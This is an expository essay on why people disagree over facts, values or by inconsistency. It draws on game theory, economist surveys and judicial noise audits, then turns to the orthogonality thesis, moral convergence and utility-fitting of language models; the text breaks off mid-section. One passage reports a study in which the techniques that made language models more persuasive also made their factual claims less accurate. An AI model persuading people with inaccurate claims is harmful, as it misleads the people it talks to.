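Suppose two shops each have to guess whether a festival will come to town, and the chance is 50%. Two information providers know the answer. The first gains 1 if the first shop guesses correctly and loses 2 if the second shop does. The other gains 1 if the second shop guesses correctly and loses 2 if the first does. If both providers stay silent, each shop is right half the time and each provider gets −0.5 on average. If either provider published the truth, both shops would be right and that provider would get −1. Staying silent is therefore an equilibrium, although both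 shops want the same information and both providers have it.

If the providers can give each shop different advice, the first provider tells the first shop the truth and the second provider tells the second shop, because each gains 0.5 by doing so whatever the other does. Both shops learn the truth, and the providers end up with −1 each, which is worse than if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues prove that personalised models protect every user in this way if, for each user separately, some weighted mix of the providers' interests in what that user does matches the user's own values. They measure this protection against a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers share.

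A public model needs a stronger condition, roughly that there are enough providers who don't want any user to do badly. The researchers tested both conditions on opinion polls, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The condition for personalised models held fairly well, though better for some groups than others, and the errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger. A new user with unusual preferences can void the guarantee for everyone who uses a public model, but with personalised models the guarantee still holds for existing users.

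### Neighbours who copy one another

People also learn from others who aren't trying to advise them. Suppose each household in a village has to hire one of two builders, Hill or Marsh. One does better work, and it is equally likely to be either. The households hire in turn, and all want the better builder. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see whom earlier households hired but not their clues.

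The first household follows its clue. If the second household's clue favours the same builder, it hires that builder too. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either builder and tosses a coin. Suppose both hire Hill. A third household whose clue favours Marsh still thinks Hill is 57% likely to be better, so it also hires Hill. Since it would have hired Hill whatever its clue was, its choice gives the fourth household no new information. The fourth household is therefore in the same position as the third and also hires Hill, as does every household after it.

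Economists call this an information cascade. In the village, there is a 79% chance that the first two choices match and start one. If each clue is right with probability $p$, the probability that the cascade settles on the right choice is, according to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*,

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

With $p = 0.7$ this is about 75%, hardly better than the 70% that each household could get alone. If the households could see one another's clues, they would eventually all hire the better builder. Without this, they do badly even though every household is rational and wants the same thing, because no household takes account of how much the others could learn from its choice.

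*Social learning with private and common values* (Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, 2006) shows that varied tastes can help people learn from each other's choices which option is better. In the model, each person's payoff depends partly on which option is better and partly on a private taste that others can't see. Under weak conditions, a long enough sequence of choices always reveals the better option. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that, for this to happen, private tastes must vary more than the common part of the payoff does, so that no amount of evidence can make everyone choose the same option.

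Suppose the better builder's work is worth 1 more than the other's, and that each household also has a personal preference for Hill over Marsh that is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 2. Even if earlier choices have made Hill 95% likely to be the better builder, some households like Marsh enough to hire him anyway. A household hires Hill with probability 74% if its clue favours him and 70% if its clue favours Marsh. Because the clue still affects the choice, other households can learn something from each one.

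However, they don't learn much from it. Averaged over the possible clues, the probability that the next household hires Hill is 72.6% if Hill is better and 70.8% if Marsh is, so it would take many such choices to tell which is better. Goeree and colleagues find that people can be almost sure of the wrong answer for a long time before suddenly changing their minds. The early households therefore benefit little from varied tastes.

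Some differences in values make people's choices less informative. Suppose farmers are deciding whether to buy land in a valley that may flood. Half of them grow rice and want it to flood, while the others want it to stay dry. If each farmer's clue about flooding is right 70% of the time and nobody knows which neighbours grow rice, half of the farmers will buy whether the valley floods or not, so nobody can learn from their choices whether it will flood. If everyone knew who grew rice, they could infer each farmer's clue from whether that farmer bought.

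To learn from one another's choices, people must also know how tastes vary. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which people repeatedly observe one another's choices. They learn the truth if everyone knows the distribution of tastes, but if they are even slightly wrong about it, they can all become almost certain of the same answer whether or not it is correct. Voting order can also reduce copying. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their seniors.

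### Four scientists and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit can divide up their work better than scientists who each choose the most promising method. Suppose four scientists are working on a problem that either of two methods might solve. If $n$ of them work on a method, it succeeds with probability $0.8(1-0.5^n)$ for the first method and $0.5(1-0.5^n)$ for the second. The first method is better for any number of scientists, but each extra scientist adds half as much to a method's chance of success as the previous one. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chances of solving the problem are as follows.

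| Scientists on first method | Scientists on second method | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.4375 | 0.6625 |

If all four choose the method they think is most likely to work, they will all choose the first. The community would do better if one of them chose the second.

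Suppose instead that each scientist wants credit, and that those who work on a successful method share one unit of it equally. With all four on the first method, each expects $0.75/4 = 0.1875$. A scientist who moved to the second method would expect 0.25, so one moves. The other three now expect $0.70/3 = 0.233$ each. If a second scientist moved, the two would expect only 0.1875 each, so nobody else moves. The scientists reach the best split without anyone organising it, although four scientists who wanted only a solution could also agree on it.

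This result depends on how the scientists share credit. Suppose that when both methods succeed, only the first to succeed earns credit, and each is equally likely to be first. A scientist working alone on the second method then expects $0.25 \times (1 - 0.35) = 0.1625$, less than the 0.1875 from joining the others. All four therefore stay on the first method, and the benefit disappears.

The wish for credit leads scientists to divide themselves between methods because each wants the credit for themselves. Including a scientist who simply loved the second method would have the same effect.

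### The responder who turns down 39

Differing values can also help by changing how others expect someone to behave. Suppose one person proposes how to divide 100 coins with another, who can accept or reject the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money will accept a single coin, because one is better than none. A proposer who knows this and also wants only money will offer 1 and keep 99.

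Now suppose the responder is proud, and that accepting fewer than 40 coins humiliates him, which he minds as much as losing 40 coins. An offer of 39 is then worth −1 to him, so he rejects it. If the proposer knows this, the best offer is 40. The proud responder therefore gets 40 coins, compared with 1 for a responder who cares only about coins.

A responder who cared only about coins could threaten to reject low offers to get more, but he would still accept a low offer if he received one. The proud responder doesn't need to threaten, because rejecting a low offer is his best choice.

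The proposer has to know about this pride, or at least suspect it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of responders are proud and the proposer can't tell which they are. Offering 40 leaves the proposer with 60 for certain, while offering 1 leaves 99 if the responder accepts it, which happens with probability $1-q$. The proposer therefore offers 40 when

$$60 > 99(1-q)$$

that is, when more than about 39% of responders are proud. Responders who care only about coins then get 40 too. If proud responders are rarer than that, everyone receives an offer of 1, and the proud ones reject it and get nothing.

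Pride can also hurt both sides when they both have it. If the proposer would be humiliated by keeping fewer than 70 coins, no division is acceptable to both, and they leave with nothing.

### Hiring someone who wants something else

People who can't change their own values can sometimes appoint someone with different values. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that a firm's owner can gain by hiring a manager who cares about sales as well as profit.

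Suppose two quarries can dig stone for free, and the price per load is 12 minus the total number of loads they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each quarry sells 4 loads at a price of 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first owner hires a manager who values each load sold at 3, on top of the profit it brings. This manager will sell more than a profit-maximising manager would, whatever the rival sells. The rival's manager expects this and cuts sales to 3 loads to limit the fall in price. The first quarry sells 6 loads at a price of 3, so it earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The first owner, who cares only about profit, therefore earns more by hiring a manager who also values sales.

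The rival's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their managers this way, each hires one who values a sale at 2.4, and each quarry sells 4.8 loads at a price of 2.4 and earns only 11.52. Both owners would prefer to return to profit-maximising managers, but neither gains by doing so alone. Their customers benefit because they pay less for stone.

As with the proud responder, the manager's values help only if the other side knows about them. If the rival didn't know about the first quarry's new manager, it would go on selling 4 loads. The new manager would sell 5.5, the price would fall to 2.5 and the first quarry would earn 13.75, less than the original 16.

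Kenneth Rogoff made a similar argument about central banks in 1985. Suppose firms and workers set wages according to the inflation they expect. If inflation is then a point higher than expected, labour becomes cheaper and employment rises by a point. Society wants zero inflation and employment 2 points above its normal level, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these targets. Unpredictable shocks also move employment, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

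Once wages are fixed, a central banker who shares society's values will be tempted to create some surprise inflation. Everyone expects this and sets wages accordingly, so it doesn't raise average employment. If the banker gives inflation $\chi$ times as much weight as employment, she will choose inflation of

$$\frac{\pi^e + 2 + s}{1+\chi}$$

where $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect and $s$ is the number of points by which a shock has reduced employment. Shocks average out to zero, so if people's expectations are right on average, average inflation is $2/\chi$. Society's own weight is 1.

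| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Part of each shock that affects employment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | one half | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.5% | four fifths | 7.0 |
| cares only about inflation | 0% | all of it | 8.0 |

Rogoff concluded that society should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, because it then does better by its own standards. But the banker should still care about employment, since a stricter banker does less to protect employment from shocks.

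The public must also know what the banker values. If society secretly appointed a banker with a weight of 4 while people still expected inflation of 2%, inflation would average 0.8%. Employment would then average 1.2 points below normal, and society's expected loss would be 13.6, higher than with a banker who shared its values. Even if everyone knows her values, the government must be unable to overrule her, because once people have fixed their wages expecting low inflation, a government that shares society's values will want to raise it.

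## Whether people differ over facts, over values or by inconsistency

An owner who hires a sales-minded manager relies on a difference in their values. But two people with the same values may still disagree because they believe different things about the world, or because one of them is tired.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. People who disagree because they have seen different evidence should agree more once they share it. People who have different values should still disagree even when they agree on every fact. If people are inconsistent, the same person should sometimes judge the same case differently the second time.

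### A survey of economists

Milton Friedman thought that economists who disagree about a policy usually disagree about what it will do. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to labour economists and to specialists in taxes and public spending at the American universities with the 40 leading economics departments. They received replies from 65 of the labour economists (39%) and 69 of the tax and spending specialists (66%).

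The economists rated several proposals on a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 100 ("strongly favor"). They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. Four other questions measured their values. Two asked how much the government should redistribute income, one of them on the assumption that redistribution would not distort the economy. The other two asked them to weigh equality against efficiency, and individual against social responsibility.

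The economists' answers about policy varied about as much as if they had marked the lines at random, with a typical standard deviation of about 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. At least three quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax.

The economists' values predicted their policy opinions much better than their estimates did. The typical correlation between a values answer and a policy opinion was 0.53 for the labour economists and 0.35 for the others. The typical correlation between an estimate and a policy opinion was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively, and it was hardly higher when Fuchs and colleagues looked only at estimates that should matter for the policy.

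They also calculated how much of the variation in opinion they could predict from values alone, from the relevant estimates alone, and from both together. For affirmative action the figures were 28%, 20% and 36%. The first two add up to more than the third because values and estimates partly go together, so some of the variation could be due to either. Subtracting the figures from one another gives this split for four of the proposals (some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding):

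| Proposal | Values only | Estimates only | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 48% | 0% | 3% | 49% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 17% | 8% | 12% | 64% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 14% | 13% | 5% | 69% |
| Fund schools more from state taxes | 3% | 16% | 8% | 73% |

Once we know an economist's values, knowing how many teenage jobs they think the minimum wage eliminates doesn't help us predict their view of it. By contrast, economists who thought that state funding of schools would raise test scores tended to favour it, and knowing their values as well did little to improve the prediction.

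The "neither" column is large everywhere. It may include inconsistency, but it also includes facts that the survey didn't ask about and different readings of the proposals. The comparison probably understates the role of facts, because careless or idiosyncratic answers average out across four broad questions about values, while an opinion was often matched with only one or two factual estimates. Even when asked how much wealth the richest 1% of households hold, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 20% to 50%, partly because some counted pensions and others didn't.

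Estimates can also strongly affect people's opinions without correlating with them. Suppose half the supporters of a petrol tax want revenue, so they like the tax less if they expect drivers to buy much less petrol. The other half want people to drive less, so the same expectation makes them like it more. The two effects cancel out, so the correlation is zero even though everyone's opinion depends on their estimate. Fuchs and colleagues mention both motives, and they found that estimates of drivers' response explained only 0.5% of the variation in support. A disagreement like this can't be divided into a share due to values and a share due to facts, because people's values determine whether a given estimate raises or lowers their support.

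### What sharing the evidence does

The economists surveyed by Fuchs and colleagues disagreed substantially about facts, even though specialists in one field read much the same research. The survey asked each economist for a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. On a typical question, 41% of the labour economists' ranges didn't include their colleagues' average estimate. If they had treated one another's estimates as evidence, as Aumann's agents do, they would have given closer estimates or wider ranges.

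One exception was the question of how much unions raise their members' pay. The middle half of labour economists answered between 10% and 15%, and only 12% of their ranges excluded the average. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who had spent many years working out why studies of the question got different results. People who have the same studies may not agree until someone explains why the results differ.

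Yet the same economists remained split over a proposal to make unions easier to form. The middle half of their opinions ran from 24 to 65 on the 100-point scale. This looks like the remaining disagreement we should expect from differing values, although they also disagreed about whether unions make firms more productive.

A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested persuasion more directly, in 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them, then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later, so evidence changed people's views on a question of fact, though most of the original belief remained.

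Changing one's mind after hearing an argument doesn't prove that one had lacked good evidence. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models changed opinions most when they made many factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so some people were evidently persuaded by less accurate information.

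Correct facts often change people's minds less when the dispute is about policy. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) gave Americans personalised information about income inequality. People became much more concerned about inequality but hardly changed their minds about taxes and benefits. The exception was the estate tax, for which support doubled when people learned how few estates pay it, so much of the opposition had apparently rested on a mistake. The remaining disagreement may not be purely about values, because many participants distrusted the government, and whether a government can be trusted to spend money well is partly a question of fact.

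Sharing evidence can even make people disagree more. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same two studies of the death penalty to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. One study suggested that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and said they held their original view more strongly afterwards.

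That looks irrational, but Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, explain why it need not be. Suppose two neighbours each think there is a 50% chance that a dam is sound, and the water company announces that it is. One neighbour thinks the company would say so 80% of the time if the dam were sound and 40% of the time if it weren't. The other thinks the company mostly lies, and reverses the two figures. By Bayes's rule, the first neighbour's probability rises to

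$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the second's falls to 1/3. If the company publishes another report, and both treat it as independent of the first, they move to 80% and 20%. They disagree about a fact, and more evidence of this kind makes it worse. They need evidence about the company's honesty instead.

### The same file on every desk

We can rule out differences in information about a case by giving everyone the same file. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit, where "noise" is unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) quotes their description of their best-known example, a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven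 years, and judges' sentences for the same defendant differed by an average of 3.5 years. Kahneman told UBS that the sentences for one case ranged from 15 days to 15 years.

The three also describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set prices for the same customers. To measure noise, they divide the difference between two quotes by their average. In Collins's example, quotes of $200 and $400 differ by 67%. Executives typically expect about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for staff who assess claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For two quotes that average $1,000, the executives expected something like $950 and $1,050, while the underwriters' median difference means something like $725 and $1,275.

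The underwriters are an especially useful case because they have a common purpose. The firm loses the customer if a quote is too high and loses money if it is too low. If the underwriters all want the right price, differing values can't explain much of the gap between their quotes.

The judges' study used short descriptions of imaginary defendants, and a judge might give these less thought than a real case. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, addressed this problem by studying an exam in Poland that affects the careers of candidates for judicial posts. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of over 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the sentence at length.

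The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that, for one offender in the exam, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time. Even those who chose prison set terms ranging from a few months to several years. The candidates were at the start of their careers and may vary more than experienced judges do, but inattention is no longer a plausible explanation for their disagreement.

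### Level, pattern and occasion

In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’*, the variation has three parts. Some judges are harsher than others across all cases, which is level noise. Judges also respond differently to particular kinds of case, which is pattern noise. And one judge may respond to the same case differently on different days, which is occasion noise. If we measure each part by its standard deviation and the parts are unrelated, then

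$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2$$

Suppose two judges usually give these sentences, in years:

| | Robbery | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Judge A is one year harsher than the overall average and Judge B is one year more lenient, so the squared level noise is 1. From this we would expect Judge A to give 7 years for robbery and 5 for fraud. Judge A gives 2 years more than expected for robbery and 2 fewer for fraud, and Judge B does the opposite, so the squared pattern noise is 4. If each judge also adds or subtracts a year depending on the day, the squared occasion noise is 1. Pattern noise then makes up two thirds of the total, and level and occasion noise make up one sixth each.

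One judge can be harsher than another on average but more lenient towards fraud. Such reversals are common, according to BI Norwegian Business School (2026), although judges who vote for a tough sentence are still stricter on average than those who don't.

Only occasion noise is inconsistency within one person. Social Science Space mentions fingerprint analysts who call the same print a match one day and inconclusive another, with no new information. In their essay, Kahneman and colleagues describe the effects of a judge's mood, tiredness and the weather as modest but detectable. They think pattern noise is usually the largest part of noise, and Econlib quotes their book to the same effect.

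Level and pattern noise could both come from stable values. *Inter-Judge Disparities After Booker* (Yang, 2025) quotes a description of the period before the United States introduced sentencing guidelines, when each judge was "left to apply his own notions of the purposes of sentencing". A defendant could receive three years from one judge when another would have given twenty. A judge who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will be harsher than one who cares only about preventing crime. A judge who hates violence more than dishonesty will resemble Judge A, but so will one who believes that robbers reoffend and fraudsters don't. An audit shows that such judges differ, which gives an employer good reason to worry, but it doesn't show whether their values or their factual beliefs are responsible.

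### Beliefs that follow values, and verdicts that hide reasons

Asking people what they believe and what they value may not separate the explanations, because the answers may not be independent. Among the economists, 30% of the correlations between values and estimates were statistically significant in the labour survey and 18% in the other survey, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that economists who favour redistribution may talk themselves into believing that it does little harm, or may favour it because they believe this. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities.

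Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the first possibility in an experiment published in 2017. They showed Americans a small table of numbers, telling some that it came from a trial of a skin cream and others that it showed what happened to crime in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Participants who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly, but they read the handgun table correctly much more often when the right answer suited their politics. Some may have doubted the unwelcome result because of what they already believed about guns, not because of what they wanted to be true. Either way, someone who asked them afterwards what the evidence showed would have recorded a disagreement about facts, even though it came from their wishes or earlier beliefs.

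Answers to questions about values can also depend on factual beliefs. In their survey of economists, Fuchs and colleagues asked about redistribution twice. When the economists were told to assume that redistribution would not distort the economy, support for it was 12 points higher on average among labour economists and 16 points higher among public economists. Their first answers had therefore partly reflected beliefs about its economic costs. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that the answers still reflect other beliefs, such as how redistribution affects crime or family stability. But they doubt that the values answers are merely opinions about policy, because those answers correlate with each other far more strongly than opinions on different policies do.

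If an apparent difference in values can turn out to be factual, an apparent agreement can turn out not to be one. Oktar and colleagues distinguish divergence, which is the distance between two people's judgements, from misalignment, which is a difference in how they represent the subject. If $P_G(S)$ and $P_U(S)$ are the probabilities that Galileo and Pope Urban VIII gave to the sun being at the centre of the universe, their divergence on that question is

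$$|P_G(S) - P_U(S)|$$

which was large. But the two pictures of the heavens made nearly the same predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Someone who asked both men only about the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed.

People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In another example from *Dimensions of Disagreement*, one person thinks that scientific research produced vaccines and the other that companies made them for profit. Each trusts the institution he considers responsible, so both support compulsory vaccination. A scandal at a drug company could turn the second person against it without changing the first person's mind. Two judges can likewise choose the same three-year sentence, one to deter others and the other to keep the offender off the streets. An audit would find no noise between them, but they would choose different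 sentences if they learned that long sentences don't deter. The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. To detect misalignment, researchers typically ask people how similar items such as planets or political issues are, and compare the patterns of their answers.

### Dividing the disagreement

How much of a disagreement comes from facts, values or inconsistency depends on the kind of decision. When economists disagree about policy, different values are the more likely explanation if a proposal redistributes money or power, and different estimates are more likely if the dispute is about whether a scheme works, as with school funding. Values can explain little of the disagreement among underwriters, which must come mostly from how they assess risks and how consistently they do it. On purely factual questions such as conspiracy theories, missing evidence can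 explain at least the part of the belief that a short, well-informed conversation removes.

In their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate that level and pattern noise in the 1981 sentencing study each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. Each judge saw each case only once, so the pattern figure also includes occasion noise. Inconsistency from case to case can therefore account for at most about half of the variance, and probably accounts for much less if stable patterns are as important as the three believe. This limit doesn't cover a bad mood that lasted through all 16 cases, which would have raised a judge's level instead.

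A better study would have the same people judge the same cases twice, some weeks apart, with the details disguised so that they didn't recognise them. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are one person's two judgements of a case, and there is no general drift between the sessions, then

$$\text{occasion}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of }(y_1 - y_2)^2$$

The researchers would then ask everyone to judge the cases again while assuming the same consequences, such as a particular chance that the offender will commit another crime. Suppose the sentences for a case have a variance of 12, and each judge's own two sentences differ by a mean square of 4. Occasion noise then accounts for 2 of the 12. If the variance falls to 7 when the judges all assume the same consequences, beliefs account for another 5. The remaining 5 would be a fair estimate of the part due to values, if the judges accepted the assumptions and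 the assumptions covered every consequence they cared about.

The researchers would also have to account for the way judges' values may shape their beliefs. They could give real evidence about reoffending to half the judges, chosen at random, and ask all of them before and after how much they care about punishment, mercy and public safety. If the evidence changed how much those judges said they cared about each, some of the 5 would be due to beliefs after all.

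## Whether values converge as reasoners become more capable

Judges who accept the same facts and still want different sentences have different values, at least for now. If they all thought harder, one might decide that her wish for revenge was a mistake, and they might end up wanting the same thing. Differing values would then be a kind of error that better reasoners make less often.

### Counting grains of sand

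In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with nearly any final goal. On this view, an AI could be far more intelligent than any person and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates why this skill could serve any goal. If an alien credibly promised people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore work it out too.

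Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also change its goals on purpose. For example, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others check that it has, because they would then offer it better deals. Many agents could come to value promise-keeping this way, but because it served their old goals.

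The thesis is about what is possible, so it would still be true if most intelligent agents happened to have similar values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about animals, but if bats and bees learn different things because their needs differ, that is no reason to expect their needs to converge as they learn more.

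### What moral realists expect

Moral realists believe some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, better reasoners might discover moral facts as they discover facts about physics, and come to share the correct values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that, if realism is true, a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

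Values will converge as reasoners become more capable only if moral facts exist, capable reasoners can find them, and finding them changes what the reasoners want. David Hume denied the last condition because he thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom thinks Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't rely on that view. Even if everyone who fully understood a moral fact felt moved by it, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever that understanding requires.

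He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

Bostrom and *Against Coercion* could therefore both be right, since his claim is about anything that plans well and the paper's is about moral agents. They would disagree only if every sufficiently good planner had to be a moral agent. *Against Coercion* also observes that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which makes it harder to see why an AI that knew the moral truth would have to act on it.

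### Values that change without meeting

Some critics of orthogonality think that greater intelligence changes an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. On the graph, they see the axes for intelligence and values as oblique, neither at right angles nor on a single line.

Suppose a householder prefers a wall to dredging, dredging to moving, and moving to a wall. If he notices the cycle and wants to be consistent, he has to reverse one of these preferences. His favourite will then be the wall, dredging or moving, depending on which he reverses. Two people who started with the same cycle could both become more consistent and end up disagreeing.

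Learning about the world can also undermine a goal. If someone whose final goal is to please the god of the river comes to believe that the god doesn't exist, she might start to care about the river itself, the people she worshipped with, or neither.

The critics add that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly. Take a household that puts the chance of a flood at 0.3 and values a wall at 80, so that not building is worth 70. A second household puts the chance at 0.6, but gives every outcome in a flood year half as much utility as the first household does, and every outcome in a dry year 1.75 times as much. For the second household, building is worth

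$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 140 = 80$$

and not building is worth $0.4 \times 175 = 70$. The two households will make the same choice whenever their options don't affect the chance of a flood. Their choices therefore don't reveal which part of each household's outlook is a belief that more thought should correct, and which is a value that more thought should leave alone.

These arguments count mainly against a stronger thesis that Yudkowsky distinguishes from the basic one. The stronger thesis is that an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the difficulty of computing that goal implies. The arguments don't rule out a consistent agent that keeps its goal no matter what it learns, and they don't support the hope that everyone's values will eventually match.

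### An argument against moral convergence

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", and think it unlikely even in reasonably good conditions. It requires people to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, but would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better, doesn't meet this standard.

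People with very different worldviews already agree about much, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is often agreement on means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure diseases. With advanced enough technology, the first might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second would think nearly worthless. People also come to agree under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the American government was pressing it to do so and the Church's president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

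Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that people agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but 17 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that the walkers aren't heading for the same place, which a realist would dispute.

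Their main argument is meant to hold whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, the correct moral view may seem alien to most people. Some could learn it and not be moved. If learning it would force them to care, they might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Superintelligent advisers might not help, because people may choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

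If moral realism is false, people have no moral facts to converge on, and their conclusions depend on many "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They may also reflect in different ways, for example by giving different weight to simple theories and to their first intuitions. If there were 20 such questions, and they had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all 20 would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

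How closely values converge matters most if small disagreements can lead to large losses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible by a given set of values. Two people who agreed on 18 of 20 questions about value might therefore each think the other's ideal future had lost nearly all the possible value. If agreement on 18 questions instead secured 90% of the value, the remaining dispute would be minor. Their argument is therefore much stronger against exact convergence than against the weaker claim that reflection would bring people's values closer together.

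### Reasons to expect some convergence

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi needs only the milder claim, that people's preferences might become similar enough to make coordination easier. Apparent differences in values may be mostly disagreements about facts. A socialist and a conservative who each pay to distribute their own side's literature might come to agree if they could learn from social science which policies work. But in the survey of economists, values predicted policy opinions better than factual estimates did, which suggests that facts would settle only part of such disputes.

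Assadi suggests that people who differ in more than their factual beliefs might still converge by discovering objective moral facts. Even if there are no such facts, they might reach similar conclusions by working out what they would want after ideal reflection. He concedes that there may be no single correct way to idealise someone's values, and that people who start with different values may end up with different ones even if they use the same method. Moorhouse and MacAskill share these doubts, and think common human preferences are far too vague to pick out one ideal future.

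Assadi also thinks that wealth could make selfish differences matter less. Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the logarithm of what they own. They can divide $R$ units between them or fight over them with even odds, in which case the loser keeps 1 unit. Fighting has an expected utility of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln R$, so each would rather accept any share larger than $\sqrt{R}$ units. That is 10% of the total when $R$ is 100, and 1% when $R$ is 10,000. They still want the same things for themselves, but there are more divisions that both prefer to fighting. Assadi warns that this depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which could change.

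Greater wealth might also leave people with more to spend on others once they had what they wanted for themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires now give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some people might also never have enough for themselves, because they could always want more galaxies or more shrines to their own image.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

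Researchers can look for convergence directly in language models, because models differ in capability and will answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that chose the most informative pairs to ask about.

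They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$F\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $F(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the mean for $x$ is 1 higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The researchers found the means and variances that best matched each model's answers, then tested how well these predicted its choices.

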